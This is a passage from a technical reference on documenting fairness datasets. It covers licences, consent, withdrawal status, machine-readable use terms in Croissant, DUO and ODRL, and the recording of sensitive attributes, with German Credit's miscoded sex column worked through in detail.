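Neither the donation policy nor the German Credit page gives the date of the change, names the person who decided on it, or indicates that UCI asked the earlier donors. Dated copies of the page in a web archive would narrow down the date, and the repository's staff may know the rest. Until someone finds out, the record should attribute the licence to UCI and list Hofmann's agreement as unknown.

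A licensor can grant only the rights it holds, and permission to put a file on a public server in 1994 is narrower than permission to let anyone sell adapted versions of it. The practical risk for German Credit is small, since the file has been public for over thirty years and describes loans from the 1970s. But a company that uses the file in a commercial product under CC BY 4.0 depends on UCI's authority to grant that licence, and the licence comes without any warranty.

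### Audits of licence labels

Mahari and colleagues found in 2023 that more than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified, and that over half of the licences on hosting sites were wrong. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences they analysed were in a different use category from the one the datasets' creators had chosen, and the label was often more permissive. Their own search cut the unspecified share from over 72% to 30%, so much of the missing information was available to anyone who read the papers and repositories.

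In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains, each leading from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. They then used a scanning program to check whether the repositories of artifacts labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause contained the licence text and a copyright notice. All three licences require anyone passing on the work to include both.

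| Permissively labelled artifacts | Number | With licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 74.2% |

The 2.3% is about 23 datasets. The test didn't cover the licences of the other 2,323 datasets in the chains. It also doesn't show that the creators of the remaining 992 tested datasets meant to withhold permission. Someone who labels their own data "MIT" has made their intention fairly clear, though Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without the licence text may fall outside the licence. The more certain harm is that later users can't preserve a notice that never existed. Even when datasets had complete notices, only 27.59% of the models trained on them kept those notices.

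UCI's tables would escape this particular criticism, because a Creative Commons licence lets people link to the terms without copying them out.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether licence terms carry through from datasets to models to applications. They sorted licences into seven categories, such as permissive, share-alike and unknown, and followed 232,270 chains. In 62.3% of these, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence. Later licences often hide the gap. Of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% led to a model with a definite licence, which they call "license laundering".

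Even where all three had a licence, 37.5% of the chains lost at least one category of terms between the dataset and the application. Permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time, but each category with stronger obligations did so less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for example, applied to the dataset in 15,678 chains and reached the application in 739.

These figures measure changes in licence labels, and a changed label isn't always a breach. Whether a trained model must carry the terms of its training data is legally disputed. The sample also covers only popular artifacts, and only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Copying a table is a simpler case because the copy contains the same data, so the original terms should come with it.

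The Books3 dataset contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label, although the rights holders had granted nothing. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. In a lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books, the court found that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. A record of Books3 with only a `license` field would have contained "MIT". The rights holders' lack of permission belonged in `underlying_rights`.

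### Consent

None of the licences above is an agreement with the people in the data. The word "consent" in UCI's policy refers to the consent of the person who collected the dataset.

In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people. Its researchers had gathered the photographs from the web without asking the people in them. Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019. Chen and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to a dispute over portrait rights (people's rights over the use of their own image). Other researchers had already copied the dataset and built on it. Racial Faces in-the-Wild, a benchmark for racial bias in face recognition, took its photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, so a fairness researcher could depend on the withdrawn dataset without having heard of it.

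Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. It has about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from more than 80 countries and territories. The participants gave informed consent to the use of their images, were paid, and can withdraw their consent.

This approach produces a much smaller dataset. MS-Celeb-1M had about a thousand times as many photographs. The small size is a serious limit for training a face recogniser but matters much less for a benchmark, because a few thousand well-documented images can reveal a gap between groups.

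If a participant withdraws, the curators have to delete that person's photographs, which changes the row count and checksum. Two papers that report results on the dataset may then have used photographs of different sets of people, so the record needs a version number and a date for each release. To ask for deletions, the curators also need to know who holds a copy, which is a good reason to require registration even though it makes access less convenient. An irrevocable licence such as CC BY 4.0 would defeat the purpose of these requests, because copyright law would allow anyone with a copy to keep sharing it.

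A yes-or-no consent field would hide most of this. Five values cover the datasets discussed here.

| Value | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `given` | People agreed; add what they agreed to and whether they can withdraw | FHIBE |
| `not_sought` | Nobody asked them | MS-Celeb-1M, COMPAS |
| `required` | The law obliged them to answer | Folktables |
| `?` | The annotator looked and found nothing | German Credit |
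| `n/a` | No real people are involved | Randomly generated data |

The compulsory answers in Folktables reach researchers under the Census Bureau's rules on confidentiality, which protect people in a different way from consent.

### Withdrawn and replaced datasets

Creators withdraw datasets for reasons that have very different implications. Chen and colleagues contrast MS-Celeb-1M with MegaFace, another set of face photographs, whose creators withdrew it when the competition it served had ended. Whether continuing to use a withdrawn dataset violates its licence depends on the terms, although Chen and colleagues hold that it always does. Someone who obtained a dataset under CC BY 4.0, for example, keeps the right to use it after the creator stops distributing it. Continued use may still breach privacy law or be wrong for other reasons, particularly if the people in the photographs objected.

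The `status` field should be `active`, `superseded`, `withdrawn` or a question mark, with the year, the reason and a link to any replacement. The record should stay in the collection because it is the one place where a user of an old copy could learn what happened.

The original German Credit file is `superseded`, although its UCI page still offers it without a warning. Since UCI hasn't formally retired the file, the record should cite Grömping's correction as the basis for `superseded`.

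### Usage terms a program can read

MLCommons makes `license` a required property in Croissant and recommends giving the web address of a standard licence. Because the field is required, an annotator who can't find a licence may guess. For COMPAS, it is better to use the property's other permitted type, `CreativeWork`, and name it "No licence found", with the date of the search. The metadata can also have its own licence. The Croissant specification spells the property for this `sdLicence`, but schema.org, the vocabulary it comes from, spells it `sdLicense`, so a program that looks for one spelling won't find the other.

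A licence URL is enough to record CC BY 4.0, but many restrictions on data about people have no standard licence. Croissant 1.1 records these restrictions in the `usageInfo` property, using terms from two outside vocabularies. The property can apply to a whole dataset or part of it.

The Data Use Ontology (DUO) is a list of codes for permitted uses. According to *Croissant* (2024), the paper that introduced the Croissant metadata format, DUO comes from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health. Code 0000042 means general research use, and 0000018 means non-commercial use only. An archive can label a dataset with the code that matches its participants' consent forms, so that researchers can search for every dataset whose terms allow their study.

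The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) can express conditions that a single code can't. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* describes terms of use as permissions, prohibitions and obligations. In Croissant, a permission names an action, and constraints limit it. The following entry would suit a survey that people may use for research but not commercially.

```
"usageInfo": {
  "@type": ["CreativeWork", "odrl:Offer"],
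  "name": "Research use, non-commercial only",
  "odrl:permission": {
    "@type": "odrl:Permission",
    "odrl:action": { "@id": "duo:0000042" },
    "odrl:constraint": {
      "@type": "odrl:Constraint",
      "odrl:leftOperand":  { "@id": "odrl:purpose" },
      "odrl:operator":     { "@id": "odrl:eq" },
      "odrl:rightOperand": { "@id": "duo:0000018" }
    }
  }
}
```

The constraint requires the purpose of the use (left operand) to equal (operator) non-commercial use (right operand). A program acting for a university lab would pass this check, while one acting for a lender would fail it and stop.

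This entry differs in two places from the example in the Croissant specification. The specification describes its example as allowing general research use, but the example's code contains 0000006, which means health or medical use. Anyone who copied the code would exclude a researcher studying hiring, whom the description allows. The example's non-commercial constraint also has no left operand, so a program can't tell what has to equal "non-commercial".

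Recording which version of the Data Use Ontology (DUO) a code comes from also helps, since the list of codes changes. The FAIR Cookbook's *Declaring data permitted uses*, a guide for life scientists, has an example that gives the ontology's name, the code and a version date together.

In its announcement of Croissant 1.1, MLCommons says it expects software agents to use these terms to check automatically whether a proposed use is allowed. The Open Data Institute, which co-wrote the release, has already added Croissant support to CKAN, widely used software for open data portals, so portals can publish DUO and ODRL terms with their metadata.

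Machine-readable use terms have three limits. They can't stop someone who already has the data, so enforcement depends on the host refusing the download. The Data Use Ontology (DUO) takes its categories from health research and has no standard code for a condition like "only for testing fairness". A curator can invent a term, but only software written to recognise it will act on it. The terms also have to exist, and 74.7% of the datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag, according to a count that Jewitt and colleagues cite.

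### The licence, consent and access fields for German Credit

The numeric file has the same entries as the original.

| Field | Original | Corrected | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| `license` | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 | Apache License (FairGround); CC BY 4.0 on the source |
| `license_evidence`* | UCI page; label dates from 2013 or later; donor's agreement ? | UCI page and donation policy | ? |
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
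| Attribution | Required (Hofmann) | Required (Grömping) | Required (Hofmann and the encoder) |
| Share-alike | No | No | No |
| `underlying_rights`* | ? (the bank's records) | ? (also the Munich file, whose record has no licence element) | ? |
| `subject_consent`* | ? | ? | ? |
| `is_accessible` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `access_conditions`* | None at UCI; login at SoBigData | None | None |
| `status`* | `superseded` (2019) | `active` | Based on superseded data |

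The consent entries may always remain unknown. The bank made these loans before West Germany's first federal data protection law took effect in 1978, and nobody seems to have published what the borrowers signed. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the loan amounts in the file have been through a monotonic transformation, which changes the figures but keeps their order, and neither the original amounts nor the formula is known. This may have been meant to protect confidentiality, since hiding the exact sums would make it harder to match a row to a customer, but the page doesn't give that as the reason.

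The table has no `usageInfo` entry because CC BY 4.0 allows any use. Adding DUO's code for general research use would make a program refuse uses that the licence permits.

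## Recording sensitive attributes

The German Credit data don't show which borrowers were women. Researchers keep comparing men with women, which the dataset's CC BY 4.0 license permits, because the file appears to have a column for sex. A useful metadata record includes what each sensitive column contains, who assigned each person's value, and which comparisons the column can't support.

### The fields

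FairGround has two fields for sensitive attributes. `sensitive_attributes` lists the available ones, such as "sex; age". `typical_col_sensitive` is a JSON dictionary that maps each sensitive column's name to what the column records. For the corrected German Credit file, it could be `{"alter": "age", "gastarb": "foreign worker"}`.

These two fields let a program find the columns, but a person also needs to know what the values mean. Five additional fields, marked with asterisks, record this.

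| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| `sensitive_categories`* | Every value in the source's own wording, with the number of people |
| `sensitive_source`* | `self_reported`, `administrative`, `perceived`, `inferred` or a question mark |
| `sensitive_person`* | Whose attribute it is: the person in the row, an author, someone depicted, an annotator |
| `sensitive_recoding`* | Any merging of categories or threshold, and who chose it |
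| `sensitive_warning`* | Attributes that the file seems to contain but doesn't |

The source's wording matters because similar labels cover different people. Fabris and colleagues note that Adult combines Asians and Pacific Islanders in one category. COMPAS has no category for Pacific Islanders and treats "Hispanic" as a race, whereas US statistics have traditionally treated it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have. An annotator who relabeled both lists as "White, Black, Asian, Other" would make the datasets look comparable when they aren't.

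Some sensitive columns describe a community rather than a person. In Communities and Crime, each row is a community, and `racePctAsian` is the percentage of its residents who are Asian, so a gap computed from that column is a gap between communities.

### Who decided each value

| Source | Example | What a gap between groups shows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | Film ratings in MovieLens | A difference between people who describe themselves differently |
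| Administrative | COMPAS | A difference between people whom an institution classified differently |
| Perceived | Race in the face dataset FairFace | A difference between people who look different to annotators |
| Inferred | Race in BUPT Faces | A difference between people whom a program sorted differently |

Few datasets fit one row perfectly. Adult's data come from Current Population Survey interviews, in which one member of a household usually answers for everyone, so a woman's recorded race may be her husband's answer. Fabris and colleagues class the US mortgage data as self-reported, but when someone applies in person and declines to answer, US rules require the lender to fill in race and sex from the applicant's appearance or surname. The source of administrative values is the least clear, since the clerk may have asked the person or only judged by appearance.

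Self-reports are usually the best way to record sensitive attributes, though the form limits the answers people can give. Fabris and colleagues found no dataset in their survey that let people describe themselves in their own words. One dataset of Bing searches uses the gender that users gave at registration, where they had only two options, so it misrepresents or excludes users of any other gender.

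For some questions, another person's perception is the better measure. Police officers who treat people differently by race are responding to the race they perceive, so the officers' descriptions in the New York police stops data are more relevant than self-reports would be. Perceived and self-reported race can differ a lot. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) cites research on Puerto Rican and Dominican respondents to the 2010 US census, whose own answers about race differed from how other people in the United States would classify them by appearance.

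Perceptions also vary between annotators and between datasets. According to Mickel's summary, *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) found that face datasets with similar racial categories apply them inconsistently. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of politicians from three African and three European countries, uses skin type instead of race labels. A surgical dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. Skin type is easier to judge from a photograph than race, but it is a narrower attribute.

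Metadata for inferred values should include an error rate, and the kind of error matters as much as the amount. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and a program that guesses race puts a random 20% of each group in the other one. The program's "white" group is then 80% white and 20% Black, with a 56% approval rate, and its "Black" group has a 44% approval rate. The measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

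Now suppose the program guesses race from addresses, and the 20 Black applicants it mistakes for white all live in expensive areas and all got loans. By its labels, 80 of 120 "white" applicants (67%) and 20 of 80 "Black" applicants (25%) got loans, so the gap more than doubles to 42 points. The program makes half as many mistakes as before, but the measured gap is much further from the true one.

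*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues) tested common methods of inferring race against the self-reported race of users of a ride-hailing service. Every method put some people in the wrong group, but the methods still detected the direction of known disparities. This supports using inferred race to find out whether a gap exists, but is much weaker support for using it to rank two fairness methods whose results differ by a point or two.

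### Why nobody can recover sex from German Credit

German Credit combines sex and marital status in one column. The code table that the UCI Machine Learning Repository has published since 1994 has five codes, each specific to one sex. Grömping's correction, available with the later file from the same archive, has four. The table also gives the number of borrowers with each code and how many repaid on time, both counted from the file.

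| Code | Meaning in 1994 table | Corrected meaning | Borrowers | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A91) | Male, divorced or separated | Male, divorced or separated | 50 | 30 |
| 2 (A92) | Female, divorced, separated or married | Female, not single; **or** male, single | 310 | 201 |
| 3 (A93) | Male, single | Male, married or widowed | 548 | 402 |
| 4 (A94) | Male, married or widowed | Female, single | 92 | 67 |
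| (A95) | Female, single | No such code | 0 | 0 |

The correct list has five descriptions but only four codes, because two descriptions share code 2. The error probably arose when someone gave each description its own code, which moved every later description down by one and left A95, the category for single women, empty. In a file of 1,000 borrowers, that was a clue that the list was wrong.

The usual way to make a sex column is to count code A92 as female and everything else as male, which gives 310 women and 690 men. Under the corrected codes, the only borrowers clearly recorded as women are the 92 single women, and this method counts all of them as men. The 310 borrowers it counts as women include an unknown number of single men.

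A researcher who uses that column finds that 64.8% of women and 72.3% of men repaid, a gap of 7.5 points. The corrected codes don't allow these rates to be calculated, because code 2 includes both men and women. If everyone with code 2 were a woman, 66.7% of women and 72.2% of men would have repaid. If everyone with code 2 were a man, the figures would be 72.8% of women and 69.7% of men. The true rates could fall outside these ranges, because the men and women with code 2 may have repaid at very different rates, so the file doesn't show which sex repaid more often.

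Leaving out the people with code 2 doesn't help. The remaining women are all single and the remaining men have all been married, so any difference between them could come from sex or marital status. Training a model to guess the sex of the 310 people with code 2 would also fail, because the file has no confirmed example of a single man or a married woman to learn from. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, widows are hard to place because the code table doesn't list them under any female category.

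The eight papers that Fabris and colleagues list as using sex after the 2019 correction are by He, Yang, Baharlouei, Lohaus and Martinez (all 2020) and by Wang, Perrone and Sharma (all 2021), each with colleagues. Software makes the mistake easy to repeat:

- AIF360 loads the data with sex and age as the default protected attributes and men as the privileged group.
- Hirzel and Feffer, four years after the correction, define the privileged group as the three codes that the old table calls male.
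- fairml has a `Gender` column, which its documentation describes as the original column without the marital status.
- The catalogue entry credited to Dua and Graff, created in December 2024, names sex as the dataset's sensitive attribute.

The correct coding was also available elsewhere. R Documentation's *creditdata*, which describes a statistics package's copy of the data, lists divorced women and single men in one category. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, a study of fairness in credit scoring, used the corrected file and warned that the errors had strongly influenced earlier research.

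The foreign-worker column has a simpler error. The 1994 table swaps the column's two values, so 963 of the 1,000 borrowers appear to be foreign workers when only 37 were. Fabris and colleagues point out that the reversal doesn't change numerical results, and the size of a gap does stay the same, but its direction changes. In the original file, foreign workers appear to repay less often than other borrowers (69% against 89%), and in the corrected file they repay more often by the same margin. With only 37 people in the smaller group, neither version supports a firm conclusion.

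### How fairness papers divide people by race

Race is harder to record than age because researchers choose the categories, and they rarely explain their choices. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 fairness papers that mention race, published at FAccT between 2018 and 2020. Twenty-four never divide people into racial categories, and another 12 leave the choice of categories to whoever applies the method. The remaining 24 use 14 different sets of categories between them.

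| Scheme | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 24 because some papers use several schemes. One paper reports results for seven categories, then five, then two, and doesn't explain whether "Other" in the five-category set includes Asian and Hispanic people. None of the papers uses the exact categories of the US census.

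Only nine of the 24 papers justify their categories. Some keep the categories that came with the data, and others use two groups because their algorithm can't handle more. One team's data had no sensitive attribute, so they used the first column with two values instead. The sample covers three early years of one conference, and one person did all the coding, so the exact counts matter less than how much the papers disagree.

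Only three of the 24 papers explain how they classify multiracial people. One has a "mixed" category, one puts them in "Other", and one leaves them out. In an invented example, a model approves 70 of 100 white applicants, 40 of 80 Black applicants, and 12 of 20 applicants who are both.

| Treatment of the 20 people | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 70.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 points |
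| Counted as Black only | 70.0% | 52.0% | 18.0 points |
| Counted in both groups | 68.3% | 52.0% | 16.3 points |

All three choices are defensible, so a researcher could pick the one that makes a method look best, and a reader wouldn't know.

Racial categories also change with place and time. Mickel points out that "Black" includes Aboriginal people in Australia, and that South Africa has a separate category, "coloured", for people of mixed ancestry who would count as Black in the United States. US federal statistics have counted Americans of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white, though many don't see themselves that way. In March 2024 the US government added a category for them, so the same person may be "white" in Folktables and something else in newer data. Mickel proposes a form called CIRCSheets, on which developers explain why they chose their racial categories and how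 people were classified.

### Merging into majority and minority

Many fairness methods accept only two groups, so when FairGround prepares data for them, it merges the values of a sensitive attribute into a majority and a minority by default. Simson and colleagues describe their defaults as transparent starting points that users can change, but defaults usually go unchanged into the results. An invented dataset of 1,000 people shows what merging can hide.

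| Group | People | Favourable outcomes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 360 | 60.0% |
| Asian | 200 | 140 | 70.0% |
| Black | 150 | 60 | 40.0% |
| Native American | 50 | 10 | 20.0% |
| *All but white, merged* | *400* | *210* | *52.5%* |

Before the minority groups are merged, the gap in approval rates between the highest and lowest groups is 50 points. After merging, the gap between majority and minority is 7.5 points, because the high rate for Asian applicants offsets the low rates for the other two minority groups. A method could close this gap by approving more Asian applicants and nobody else.

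The majority group in a dataset can be the disadvantaged one. Black defendants are the largest racial group in the two-year COMPAS file, with 3,175 of 6,172 people. Merging groups by size would make them the majority and put white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants together in the minority. Anyone who assumed that the minority was the group at risk of discrimination would read the results backwards.

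Merging can still be reasonable when groups are very small. The two-year COMPAS file has only 11 Native American defendants, so one person's outcome would move that group's rate by nine percentage points. It is better to publish the counts and outcomes for the original categories and use the merged version only for methods that require it. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) objects more broadly to treating race as a single variable with a few interchangeable values, because this erases the particular kinds of oppression that each group faces. Publishing the original categories keeps the groups separate but doesn't resolve that objection.

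### The statistics that software computes

Once the columns are known, a program can describe the groups. The table below lists the ten invented loan applicants from the first section, with two more columns.

| Person | Group | Repaid | Years in job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | older | 1 | 12 | 900 |
| 2 | older | 1 | 9 | 400 |
| 3 | older | 1 | 7 | 1,200 |
| 4 | older | 1 | 5 | 300 |
| 5 | older | 0 | 3 | 150 |
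| 6 | older | 0 | 2 | missing |
| 7 | younger | 1 | 4 | 200 |
| 8 | younger | 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 9 | younger | 0 | 1 | missing |
| 10 | younger | 0 | 1 | missing |

**Group share** (FairGround calls it prevalence) is 0.6 for the older applicants and 0.4 for the younger ones. FairGround also computes the difference between the shares, 0.2, and their ratio, 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. A ratio close to 1 means the groups are nearly the same size.

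**Base rate** is 0.67 for the older applicants and 0.50 for the younger, as before.

**Missing values by group.** One of six older applicants (17%) and two of four younger ones (50%) have no savings figure, and none of these three repaid. If a researcher deletes the incomplete rows, the repayment rate is 0.80 for older applicants (four of five) and 1.00 for younger ones (two of two). The deletion alone makes the younger group look safer than the older group.

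**The Gini-Simpson index** measures how evenly people are spread across groups. It is 1 minus the sum of the squared group shares:

GS = 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 1 − 0.52 = 0.48

The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two people drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different groups. Its maximum is 0.5 for two groups and 0.75 for four, so it is comparable only between datasets with the same number of groups. In the merging example, the index is 0.575 for the four original groups and 0.48 for the two groups left after merging.

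Simson and colleagues also apply the formula to base rates, which, unlike group shares, need not add up to 1. If 80% of people in each of two groups have the favourable outcome, the formula gives 1 − (0.64 + 0.64) = −0.28, which can't be a probability. A record should give the two base rates instead of this number.

**Sensitive AUC** measures how well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute. FairGround trains a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to predict the group from the non-sensitive features and computes the area under the ROC curve. That area is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of one group a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

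Ten people are too few for a random forest, but years in the job can serve as the score. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one older and one younger applicant. Persons 1 to 4 have been in their jobs longer than all four younger applicants, which gives 16 pairs. Person 5 has been in the job longer than three of them, which adds 3. Person 6 has been in the job longer than two and ties with one, which adds 2.5 because a tie counts as half. The total is 21.5, and 21.5 / 24 is about 0.90.

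Deleting the age column would hide very little, because a model could work out most people's age group from their job history. In Adult, the `relationship` column reveals sex more directly, through the values "Husband" and "Wife". Simson and colleagues found that sensitive AUC helped predict how much every method they tested would change the equalized odds difference. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. This is a pattern across 136 scenarios, many of which share a dataset, and it doesn't show that a high sensitive AUC causes a method to fail.

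The share, base rate and sensitive AUC cannot be used to detect wrong labels. All three would look normal if computed from the false sex column in German Credit.

### Text and images

In a table of loans, the sensitive attribute describes the borrower. A comment or photograph can involve several people, so the metadata has to specify which of them the attribute describes.

| Person | Example | What a gap shows |
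|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Groups named in Civil Comments | Software treats comments about some groups differently |
| Author | Dialect of tweets in TwitterAAE | Software treats comments by some groups differently |
| Depicted | Gender and skin tone in Occupations in Google Images | Software shows or recognises some groups differently |
| Annotator | Age or gender of the people who rated a comment | The labels depend on who did the rating |

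Civil Comments is a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings and labels for the groups they mention. It was used in a competition to fix a fault in early toxicity filters, which had learned to treat words such as "gay" as toxic because so many abusive comments contain them. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 30 of 100 harmless comments that mention gay people and 5 of 100 that don't. This shows that the filter is biased against the topic, but not that it flags gay users more often, because the labels don't identify who wrote the comments. A reader could draw either conclusion from a record that lists only "sexual orientation" in `sensitive_attributes`.

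Datasets of photographs often don't record where their labels came from. According to Fabris and colleagues, curators who use a program to label gender or race rarely report its accuracy, and the documentation of face datasets hardly ever explains the choice of categories. They recommend measuring the program's accuracy separately for each group. The race field in a face dataset should also include "perceived by annotators" or "predicted by [program name]", since the people pictured did not report their own race.

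Annotators should count the people depicted both across the whole dataset and within the categories where a stereotype is likely. MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, has roughly one woman for every three men, but in its pictures of kitchens the numbers are almost equal. A record that gives only the overall ratio would not show this difference.

### Whether to collect these attributes at all

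The reason to collect sensitive attributes is that nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who is in each one. The sensitive AUC of 0.90 is evidence that leaving the column out doesn't make a system neutral. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) describes a dilemma: a system that ignores race will reproduce the inequality in its data, but a system that uses race has to rely on categories that society created to rank people.

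The first argument against recording sensitive attributes is privacy. Fairness datasets often combine an attribute such as race with information people would rather keep private, such as debts or arrests. COMPAS also includes names. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe risks to individuals, including loss of privacy and being put in the wrong category, and risks to whole communities, such as more surveillance in the name of fairness. Data protection law may also forbid collecting these attributes.

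Several techniques can address the privacy objection, but each has a drawback. Curators can release only group totals, as the credit-score dataset FICO does, but then nobody can train a model on individuals. They can add noise, which makes small gaps harder to detect. They can restrict the detailed file to approved researchers, as the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth does with postcodes, but this discourages people from checking each other's work. They can also merge small groups, since the groups most in need of an audit are often the easiest to identify, but this hides those groups' outcomes, as happened when the Native American row disappeared above.

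Misclassification is a stronger objection to labels assigned by outsiders than to self-reports. People whom an annotator puts in the wrong category have no chance to object, and a result about "women" may describe people who are not women. Fabris and colleagues prefer self-reports for this reason. They also accept that outside labels are sometimes the only way to test for a bias. For example, an auditor studying image search results for "doctor" cannot ask the people pictured how they identify.

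These objections are weaker for a benchmark than for a live system. A lender that wants to monitor fairness continuously needs the race of every applicant, whereas a benchmark needs data from a few thousand people who agreed to take part, as FHIBE's participants did. In existing datasets the attributes are already public, so refusing to document them, for example by omitting where the race column in COMPAS came from, does not protect the people in the data.

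### The sensitive-attribute fields for German Credit

The bank's records are the source of every value, but nobody has published how the bank learned the answers.

| Field | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| `sensitive_attributes` | age; foreign worker | Same |
| `typical_col_sensitive` | Columns 13 and 20 | `alter`, `gastarb` |
| `sensitive_categories`* | Age in years; foreign worker yes/no, with the meanings reversed | Age in years; foreign worker yes (37), no (963) |
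| `sensitive_source`* | `administrative` | Same |
| `sensitive_person`* | Borrower | Same |
| `sensitive_recoding`* | None in the file; AIF360 and others split age at 25 | Same |
| `sensitive_warning`* | Column 9 does not give sex or marital status | `famges` does not give sex or marital status |
| Group share, 25 or under | 19.0% | Same |
| Base rate, 25 or under / over 25 | 57.9% / 72.8% | Same |
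| Gini-Simpson index, age split at 25 | 0.31 | Same |
| Missing values | None | None |

The warning has to name the combined column, which UCI's page for the corrected file calls `personal_status_sex`. If the record just omits sex from `sensitive_attributes`, a user who sees that column name will probably assume that the annotator forgot to list sex.

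## Storing the record in a form machines can read

So far, the German Credit fields are in five human-readable tables. A program needs them in one file, under names it can recognise without help. The three common ways to do this differ in who can read, search and check the result.

### Three ways to store a record

The simplest format is a spreadsheet with one row per dataset and one column per field, like the annotated columns of FairGround. Anyone can open it and filter by licence. But a cell holds one piece of text, so annotators have to pack several facts into it. FairGround does this with semicolons, minus signs and a JSON dictionary. A program that reads the spreadsheet has to handle each of these conventions, which aren't explained in the spreadsheet.

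The Fabris group chose linked data for its data briefs. Linked data stores a record as three-part statements, such as "German Credit", "sensitive feature", "age". Datasets and properties have their own web addresses, so other people's data can refer to them. *Fairness Dataset Ontology* (Piva, Fabris and colleagues, 2022) defines the schema, which imports existing vocabularies for data catalogues and publications. Piva explains in a University of Padua thesis which terms the group had to add, including the sample size, the data format, and the links from datasets to domains and fairness tasks. A program can use those links to find the datasets researchers have used for a task, and then their papers.

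Few fairness researchers write queries over linked data, so the group also built a website, which Fabris, Giachelle and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Search Engine for Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. The site offers text search with filters for domain, task and sensitive attribute, but not for licence, country or years covered, because the data brief has no such fields. Someone looking for openly licensed data about European borrowers would have to read the descriptions.

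Croissant is built for software that loads data. According to MLCommons, a tool can use a Croissant file to load a dataset into PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX with a few lines of code. It is also by far the most widely used of the three. The Open Data Institute counts over 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face alone. Hugging Face generates these files automatically and fills in only the core fields, so the count is weak evidence of how many datasets have a documented purpose or documented biases.

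| | Spreadsheet | Fairness Dataset Ontology | Croissant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Anyone | People through the website, programs that read linked data | Machine-learning libraries, dataset search engines |
| How to search it | Filter one file | Text, domain, task, sensitive attribute | Any search engine that indexes the dataset's page |
| Who can validate it | Whoever writes a script | Any linked-data parser, for syntax | Anyone, with a public validator |
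| Main weakness | Private conventions | No licence, country or years covered | Few fields made for fairness research |

For a collection of a few dozen datasets, I would keep the spreadsheet as the working copy and generate Croissant files from it, because people edit spreadsheets more willingly than nested code.

### How a Croissant file is built

Croissant files are written in JSON-LD. JSON is a plain-text format of names and values, and LD ("linked data") adds a lookup table, `@context`, that maps short names to full web addresses. For example, it maps `license` to a specific property in schema.org, the vocabulary that search engines read on web pages, so the term's meaning doesn't depend on who wrote the file.

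A Croissant file has four layers. The first describes the dataset as a whole, mostly with schema.org properties. The second lists the resources, where a `FileObject` is one file and a `FileSet` is a group of similar files, such as a folder of photographs. The third describes the structure, where a `RecordSet` is a table and each `Field` is usually a column. (Croissant uses "record" for a row of data, not for the dataset's metadata record.) The fourth describes what the values mean, for instance by marking a column as an integer or as the label a model should predict.

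MLCommons requires a name, description, licence, web page, creator, publication date and list of files, plus three technical entries (the context, the type and the version of the format). The publication date is the only date it requires. For the corrected German Credit file, that date is 2019, more than forty years after the loans were made.

MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds 20 properties for responsible AI, covering collection and preprocessing, annotation, known biases and limitations, recommended uses, social impact, and sensitive information. The designers chose these properties after comparing existing forms of documentation, including the Padua group's vocabulary. Nineteen of the 20 hold free text, so a program can find the paragraph on biases in any conforming file but can't compare two such paragraphs.

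### Where each field goes

The table matches this reference's fields to the three formats. An asterisk marks a field that FairGround lacks, and a dash means the format has no place for the field.

| Field | FairGround column | Data brief field | Croissant or schema.org |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and aliases | `dataset_name`, `dataset_aliases` | Name | `name`, `alternateName` |
| Variant | `dataset_variant_id` | Variants | – (`version` covers successive releases) |
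| Creators | `affiliation` | Affiliation of creators | `creator` |
| Derived from* | – | – | `prov:wasDerivedFrom` |
| File address | `download_url` | – (link to a landing page) | `contentUrl` |
| Checksum* | – | – | `sha256` |
| Purpose | `description_public` | Description | `description`, `rai:dataUseCases` |
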